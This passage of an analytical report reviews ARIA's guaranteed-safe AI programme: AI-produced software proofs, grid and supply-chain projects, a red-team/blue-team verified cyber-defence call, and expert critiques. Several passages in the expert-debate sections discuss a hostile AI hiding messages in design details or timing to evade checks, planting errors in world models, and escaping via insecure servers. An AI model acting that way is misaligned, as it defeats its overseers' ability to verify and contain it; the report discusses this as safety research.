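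The agents verified a small test program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one messages. They did not verify the whole library, and the proof leaves out key generation. It also relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust, nearly three times the length of the seL4 kernel. This figure gives a measure of the problem Ammann warned about, that trust concentrates in the specifications.

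*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that common benchmarks for the proof assistant Coq consist almost entirely of programs that do one thing at a time. They omit concurrency and shared memory, which make real software much harder to verify. *Vero* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents must write and verify whole software repositories, and warns that even carefully prepared specifications can contain subtle errors.

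Together with Anthropic's proofs about 123 open-source libraries, these results are good evidence for the first link in the 2026 chain. AI can now produce proofs about real software at a scale that is impractical for human specialists. The results support the 2024 chain much less, because engineers can describe exactly the instructions of the processor that runs Signal's code, but nobody has an equivalent description of an electricity grid.

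### The infrastructure projects

ARIA first attempted to deal with physical systems in 2025. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams across Britain working on quantitative guarantees for AI in fields such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. Their projects ranged from supply chains to automated driving.

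One of the two Oxford-led projects, SAGEflex, works on a version of the grid problem in Dalrymple's thesis. A low-carbon British grid will have to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, too many for a traditional central controller. Multi-agent reinforcement learning would instead let each device learn to make its own decisions while working with the others. The University of Oxford says that grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees, which supports Dalrymple's assumption that a guarantee would have economic value. But the team set out to produce safety specifications, test problems and a software platform, which are early steps toward a controller that runs part of the grid.

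The medicine supply-chain project, SAILS, shows how much work comes before any proof. Its leaders, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. The team then built a library and mathematical models of the processes they described, and picked out the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. ARIA says the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

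These interviews suggest that there is demand, and they show that a small team can start to build a world model of a messy industry by asking the people who run it. They don't show that the model is accurate enough to support a guarantee. A useful next step would be to compare the model's predictions with a year of real deliveries, including unexpected shortages.

ARIA's account of the programme includes no AI controller, in any field, that has gone into live operation with a quantitative guarantee. The larger second phase might have produced one, but ARIA dropped that phase when it turned to cybersecurity. Nobody has carried out the demonstration at the start of the 2024 chain, so it has not failed, but the programme no longer has a funding round meant to produce it.

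Some of the mathematical work continues. ARIA's list of *Funded projects* includes work at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates, the probabilistic counterparts of barrier certificates. Other theory teams are working on ways to represent different kinds of uncertainty. ARIA wants the theory teams to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems could write world models and specifications, which is much less than a grid operator would need.

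### The cybersecurity call as an experiment

In May 2026, ARIA offered £20m to test whether AI can make formally verified cyber defence practical at scale. "Blue teams", usually of two to four people, build software components and prove their key security properties. Each team can expect about £2.5m to £3.5m, and ARIA allows for up to £200,000 of computing per cycle. Separately, ARIA sought one independent red team to attack everything the blue teams build.

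The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies for six weeks, the red team attacks for one week, and in the last week the blue team studies the results and agrees its next target with ARIA. The red team can watch the work throughout, so it starts its attack week well prepared. ARIA chose short cycles because AI is improving so quickly that a target fixed in 2026 might look trivial by the programme's end in November 2027.

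Suggested targets include the software that lets administrators log in to servers remotely, components that fit around old equipment in critical infrastructure, and the systems on which AI models run. The last is most directly connected to AI risk, since a break-in could let someone steal or tamper with a model. ARIA also wants teams to verify proof checkers. It expects AI systems searching for proofs to find any flaw that makes a checker accept a false proof, which would undermine every guarantee that depends on that checker.

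By October 2026, ARIA had backed eight projects with £22m, slightly more than it first offered. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. If the teams started on 1 September as planned, they have faced one week of attacks, with a second due in mid-December. The programme page lists no results yet. ARIA is still taking proposals and reviews them quarterly.

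One strength of the design is that independent attackers can find mistakes in the specification and assumptions that a proof checker cannot. Another is that ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so other researchers can look for such mistakes too.

ARIA's cycle is weaker than DARPA's test as a comparison. DARPA's red team first broke into the original vehicles, which made its later failure informative. ARIA's cycle has no matching attack on the unverified component that the verified one would replace. If the red team fails to break a verified login system in a week, that might be because of the proof or because a week is too short. Targets will also change from cycle to cycle, so a run of successes could mean that the method is improving or that teams are choosing what they know they can prove. ARIA could fix much of this with little extra effort by having the red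 team attack the old component as well and publishing both results.

Adoption will be harder to measure by late 2027. ARIA says that technical success alone is not enough, and it judges proposals partly on their route to real use. If a team has taken no steps towards deployment or commercial use within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require the team to license the work openly. This is a sensible response to what happened after HACMS, but it can only make a component available, and operators of old power stations will still have to install it.

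### Does proof favour the defender?

The call rests on an argument about whether attackers or defenders win when both have powerful AI. At present, attackers have the advantage because they need only one vulnerability, while defenders must fix them all. ARIA thinks this advantage comes from how people build software and is not inevitable. Its claim covers what it calls "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending data to code. Such an attack succeeds when some input makes the code do something its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify everything the code may do and prove that it does nothing else, there is no such input for an attacker to find.

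The argument is sound within its limits, and HACMS is good evidence for it. A more capable attacker can search faster for a flaw, but that doesn't help if the flaw doesn't exist. When AI is improving rapidly, proof is more attractive than patching because it can rule out a whole class of bugs, even against future attackers, instead of removing one bug at a time.

However, ARIA excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, corrupt a supplier's product or measure physical signals from a chip. Proofs can also leave out parts of the software or hardware. When researchers stress-tested CompCert, they found bugs in a part that its proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware, though none in the verified core. ARIA therefore wants proofs to cover the compiled code and the hardware, but it admits that many processors are described only in prose manuals, which are hundreds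 of pages long and sometimes ambiguous.

Attackers will also adapt. If verified software blocks technical attacks, criminals can go back to phishing, which AI also makes easier. ARIA replies that defenders could then concentrate on fewer kinds of attack, which would make a successful attack harder. That seems right, but it falls short of a decisive advantage for defenders.

The same problem affects ARIA's estimate that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. ARIA starts with a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020, twice as much as in 2015. It assumes another doubling by 2025, to £10 trillion, and attributes 30–40% of the total to pure cyber. That gives £3–4 trillion, so "at least a trillion" looks cautious.

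The inputs are doubtful. ARIA calls the projection naive, and £10 trillion would be about a tenth of annual world output. The 30–40% comes from industry reports on security breaches, and a share of breaches may differ from their share of the cost. Badly configured systems are one of ARIA's own exclusions, but its description of the 30–40% doesn't mention that exclusion, so the figure may include losses that no proof of the code would prevent. The full benefit would also require verifying nearly all the software that attackers exploit. Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever verify all software to the highest standard, and recommend concentrating on the parts that protect the rest.

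The estimate is a poor forecast of what the programme will achieve, but a £20m experiment can be justified without a good one. If verified components saved just 1% of the claimed £1 trillion a year, the £10bn annual saving would cover the whole programme's £59m cost in a little over two days.

### Whether the work needs ARIA

Private companies produced some of the best evidence for ARIA's approach. Google DeepMind and Anthropic published their proofs in the autumn of 2026, when ARIA's blue teams had barely started, and DeepMind released its verification materials for public use. Start-ups are also entering the field. Dina (2026) reports in *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* that Sequent sells a tool that takes safety rules in plain language and uses AI to search for machine-checkable proofs.

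Sequent's first paying customer is Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange. In 2023, attackers exploited a compiler bug to take more than $60m from Curve and other projects. Sequent has since proved that no user of one type of Curve pool can take more than a set amount from depositors. Curve had reason to pay because it knew what a bug could cost and would itself benefit from the proof.

Many of ARIA's targets have no such customer. Thousands of companies may depend on a free software library that none of them owns, and each can hope that another will pay to verify it, so public funding makes sense there. Start-ups of Sequent's size are also unlikely to verify the world's shared software soon, because Sequent's entire funding round was smaller than the grant ARIA planned for a single blue team.

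The large AI companies pose a stronger challenge. Dalrymple cancelled the £18m award on the grounds that general-purpose models would achieve its goal anyway. That reasoning now applies to any blue team whose main result would be that AI can prove things about important software, since Google and Anthropic have already shown this. ARIA adds more where it pays for independent attacks, gets components into old infrastructure or verifies the checkers that everyone else relies on. The physical projects also had a good claim to public money, because progress on software proofs does not produce a trustworthy model of a grid or a medicine supply chain.

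## What outside experts say

Researchers have argued over guaranteed safe AI since 2024, mostly in talks, essays and comment threads, and they offer reasons rather than measurements. Most wrote before Ammann's 2026 thesis, and most discuss the wider family of approaches, not ARIA's programme. The leading supporters also have a stake in the approach, since Ammann, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro all signed the 2024 position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

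Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a 2025 survey of technical safety research, is the nearest thing to a neutral overview. It estimates that 10 to 100 people work full-time on the approach and lists ARIA among the main names. It classes the approach as preparation for the worst case, in which the AI itself may be hostile. According to the entry, the approach requires making formal concepts match the things people care about, but does not require finding a way to make an AI reveal what it knows. The entry does not judge whether ARIA's plan would work. HASH, the start-up behind the medicine supply-chain project, calls the 2026 thesis a "substantial evolution" of the original vision, but ARIA funds HASH.

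### Modelling the physical world

Ammann answered the critics in early 2025, while she was helping to run the programme. Her reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends the wider approach as worth serious investment, but does not claim that it will succeed or that it would solve every AI risk. The two criticisms she found most substantial, an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, both concern the wider approach.

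Dickson's main objection was that a proof applies to a model, and the world always differs from the model. Engineers verified the software that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program would run as designed, not that the lander would touch down safely or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. A guarantee about physical events would also need detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson thought that a guarantee against the threats that matter most, such as an engineered virus, could require simulating a whole human body.

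Dickson also accused supporters of promising a zero failure rate. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who has since joined ARIA's team, replied that the approach is meant to set an upper limit on the probability of harm. He cited Dalrymple's first thesis, so this part of the debate does concern ARIA's programme. Dickson answered that the distinction matters little when one failure would be a disaster, because nobody wants a DNA synthesiser that makes a pathogen 1% of the time.

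He has a point, because even with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per order, a machine that filled 10,000 independent orders could have a 63% chance of making something dangerous at least once. Grid operators can accept a higher risk of failure than biosecurity officials can, because engineers can restore power after a blackout. The approach therefore looks better suited to power grids than to some of the catastrophes that supporters cite to explain its importance.

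Ammann responds to the modelling problem by arguing that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, engineers can rely on that without knowing the exact temperature or starting conditions. She gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the bat's soft rubber hitting the ball. The researchers added three imaginary springs, which approximated the rubber well enough for the robot to beat most humans. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody had certified how far the springs might differ from real rubber. The robot is evidence that a crude model can be useful, but a guarantee needs a model whose errors have a known limit.

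Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, scientists could compare every protein it makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus in. They would not have to simulate a body. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann imagines building on it by creating a library of antibodies against each threatening protein, refusing to synthesise anything that no antibody can stop, and constantly monitoring for outbreaks. She admits that this is beyond current abilities. The test would also miss a sequence that codes for a toxin instead of a virus.

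Hatfield-Dodds scorned an earlier proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro for provably safe DNA synthesisers, which he thought would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that Hatfield-Dodds had misread the proposal, which called for a biosafety board to list permitted sequences and a proof that the machine would make nothing else. That is far more feasible, but only because the board makes the biological judgement and the proof just has to show that the machine keeps to the list.

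In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one sceptic called the world model in Dalrymple's own plan "very likely to be totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. An AI might submit code that exploits a flaw nobody else knows about. If the world model can't tell such code from safe code, a cautious gatekeeper must reject everything. A world model that can tell the difference probably needs to be nearly as intelligent as the AI.

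A defender of the plan replied that the model needs to predict only what the safety specification mentions. For example, engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. The sceptic answered that existing tools already handle such cases, and asked for a problem that is beyond those tools but doesn't need a model as clever as the AI. That request is a good test for ARIA's physical projects. A grid with millions of batteries and heat pumps is a plausible candidate, because the physics of power lines is well understood and the hard part is coordinating the devices.

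Omohundro thinks that any complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit its flaws. He does not think proof makes safety easy. His is a strong argument that society needs proofs, but it gives no reason to expect them where Dickson thinks they are impossible.

The two sides also disagreed about how much AI would help. Dickson expected it to speed up proof writing much more than modelling and specification, which he saw as the hardest parts. If those had to wait for superintelligence, the help would come too late. Ammann expected AI to assist modellers much as it already assisted programmers, by suggesting additions and finding cases missing from a draft. She did not want to automate the work fully, because a scheming AI could then plant errors in the model.

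Both have been partly right. Omohundro predicted in early 2025 that AI theorem-proving would soon be powerful and widely available, and it now is. But ARIA's infrastructure teams have not reported comparable progress in modelling physical systems.

### Closed tasks and open-ended harms

A checker can rule out a harm only if someone can define it. In an Alignment Forum exchange that appears in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Joe Collman asked Dalrymple what specification would allow an AI to change Collman's ideas radically but not to drive him insane. Collman doubted that writing such a specification would be much easier than giving an AI human values in full.

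Dalrymple largely agreed. Until somebody solves that larger problem, he thought, highly capable systems should affect people's minds only through the results of tasks that people have approved. That rules out general-purpose chatbots that are equally capable. He believed the economy could still grow enormously without them, for example through robots that install solar panels without hurting animals and speak to people only from a fixed script. But he conceded that such tasks might not end the period of acute danger. His 2024 argument depended on safeguarded systems ending that period by defending society against rogue AI, so the tasks he could specify might not be enough.

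Collman also worried that a sufficiently cautious specification would stop the AI from doing anything. Dalrymple considered this the most likely way for the approach to fail. The failure itself would be safe, but customers would then turn to AI without a gatekeeper.

Dalrymple recognised that a malicious AI might hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of a design that passed every check. He expected that penalising needless complexity in training would reduce this risk, and hoped to fund an experiment on it by the end of 2025. Collman replied that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving things out. He objected to calling a system "guaranteed safe" when researchers had merely failed to find a way it was unsafe.

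In her reply, Ammann suggests a stricter remedy, requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information. But most engineering problems have many good solutions, so she would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry. An AI that picks freely among a thousand acceptable designs can convey about ten bits. A commenter pointed out that the bits add up with each use, and that an AI could leak more through how much time or energy it takes to answer. Nobody knows how many bits a person can safely receive from a hostile superintelligence.

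Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, in which individual decisions either don't matter or average out. Her examples include electricity grids and supply chains. She does not claim that it can make chatbots safe. Engineers in suitable fields can specify which conditions a system must avoid without defining everything people value, and outsiders can inspect these specifications. Each application would be narrow, but she expects the same workflow to produce many of them.

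Hatfield-Dodds complained in the comments that advocates cite closed, well-understood fields when arguing that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI when arguing that it is important. He acknowledged that different people often make the two arguments. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover. Dalrymple's game model depends on the answer, because it assumes that rivals could earn a worthwhile share of AI's value while holding back.

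### Verified tools and their competitors

Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports formal verification as part of a portfolio but objects to what people claim for it. He argues that even a small language model has far too many parameters for verification tools to handle. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the approach checks what a model proposes to do, not its internal workings. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, since somebody must then show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend that time studying the threats directly.

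He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for generally capable AI. He argues that machine learning will outperform hand-designed software at many tasks, so people who restrict themselves to verified tools will lose out to people who don't. Somebody must still deal with the risks from the AI that others keep using. He also thinks a tool is easy to turn into an agent. A user can ask it for the best next action, send the answer to a robot, and repeat.

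Omohundro replied that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved without having goals of its own. Governments might be able to enforce this limit if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres. But he acknowledged that recent results suggested dangerous models could be small enough to run on a phone, and concluded that society needed infrastructure that powerful AI could not subvert. ARIA reached a similar position about a year later, when it dropped its larger infrastructure phase.

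In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it has quantitative safety bounds, just as companies may not sell a drug without figures for its side effects. His proposal concerns AI in general, not ARIA's programme. In a country that enforced such a law, verified systems would no longer have to compete with unverified ones. Other countries would still have to agree, so the difficulties in Dalrymple's game model would remain.

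The comparison with drugs is a better argument for numerical limits than for proofs. Regulators learn how often a drug causes side effects from tests on a sample of patients, so a similar law for AI might accept good test results. Tegmark wants more than test results because a superintelligent adversary, unlike a drug, would look for the cases that testing missed.

Tegmark also describes an experiment with Ziming Liu, meant to show that what a machine learns can be proved correct. They trained a small neural network to add binary numbers, and an automated method turned what the network had learned into ordinary Python code. They then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers the network never saw in training. Tegmark calls this a toy example. It avoids the hardest part of the problem, because everyone already agrees on what correct addition is.

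### Cyber risk and catastrophic risk

The turn to cybersecurity in 2026 answered several of these objections. To prove that a login program resists attack, engineers must describe the program and what an attacker can send to it, which is far less than they would need to prove that an AI's output will harm nothing anywhere. For that, they would have to describe everything that output might affect, including undiscovered flaws in other people's servers. Dickson doubted only this more ambitious kind of proof. He thought it worthwhile to keep verifying code for systems such as power plants and water treatment works, but he expected the answer to the gravest AI threats to come from elsewhere.

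Ammann had already argued for securing software in her 2025 reply, because an AI that finds bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders. She also cited early evidence that coding assistants were making software less secure. Verified software might instead let defenders leave the "cat-and-mouse game entirely", and so help society get through the arrival of more powerful AI. In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that his first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once communicated over dedicated wires but now often use the internet.

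Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be great, but wrote that "it's not really an AI safety agenda". He added that it could be part of one. Other commenters saw a closer connection between security and AI safety. One imagined a developer that hoped to use a powerful, trustworthy AI to slow the race towards more dangerous ones. A rival could ruin this plan by stealing a copy of the AI, and the commenter thought the leading companies were nowhere near secure enough to stop a determined state.

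Security also matters to researchers who want to get useful work out of AI systems that may be hostile, because ordinary software has to contain those systems. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Quinn Dougherty recalls that one such researcher told him "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot" and asked him to make sure SSH wasn't broken. SSH is the standard software for remote login, one of the targets in ARIA's cybersecurity call.

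Verified software can therefore lower catastrophic risk as well as ordinary cyber risk, but the size of the effect depends on what people verify. Protecting the servers that hold an advanced model could prevent a theft or an escape with worldwide consequences, while protecting an online shop mostly prevents fraud. Dougherty also warns that a defence can include one sound component and still have many weaknesses.

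The change of course also strengthens part of Hatfield-Dodds's criticism. ARIA no longer needs the world to give up unrestricted AI, so its plan doesn't depend on verified tools outcompeting it. But the plan now offers even less protection against the risks of unrestricted AI. Dalrymple also told ARIA that frontier companies could use the toolkit to train their next models in formal reasoning. That would make the toolkit more useful, but it would also make general-purpose AI more capable, which is in tension with the fears that led to the programme.

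Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" in early 2025 and said he would love to see a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this unfair because the position paper was less than a year old and ARIA was helping to fund projects that would test the approach. The criticism no longer applies to verified software, largely because of work by Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It is harder to dismiss for physical systems, where ARIA has not yet reported a gatekeeper in live operation.
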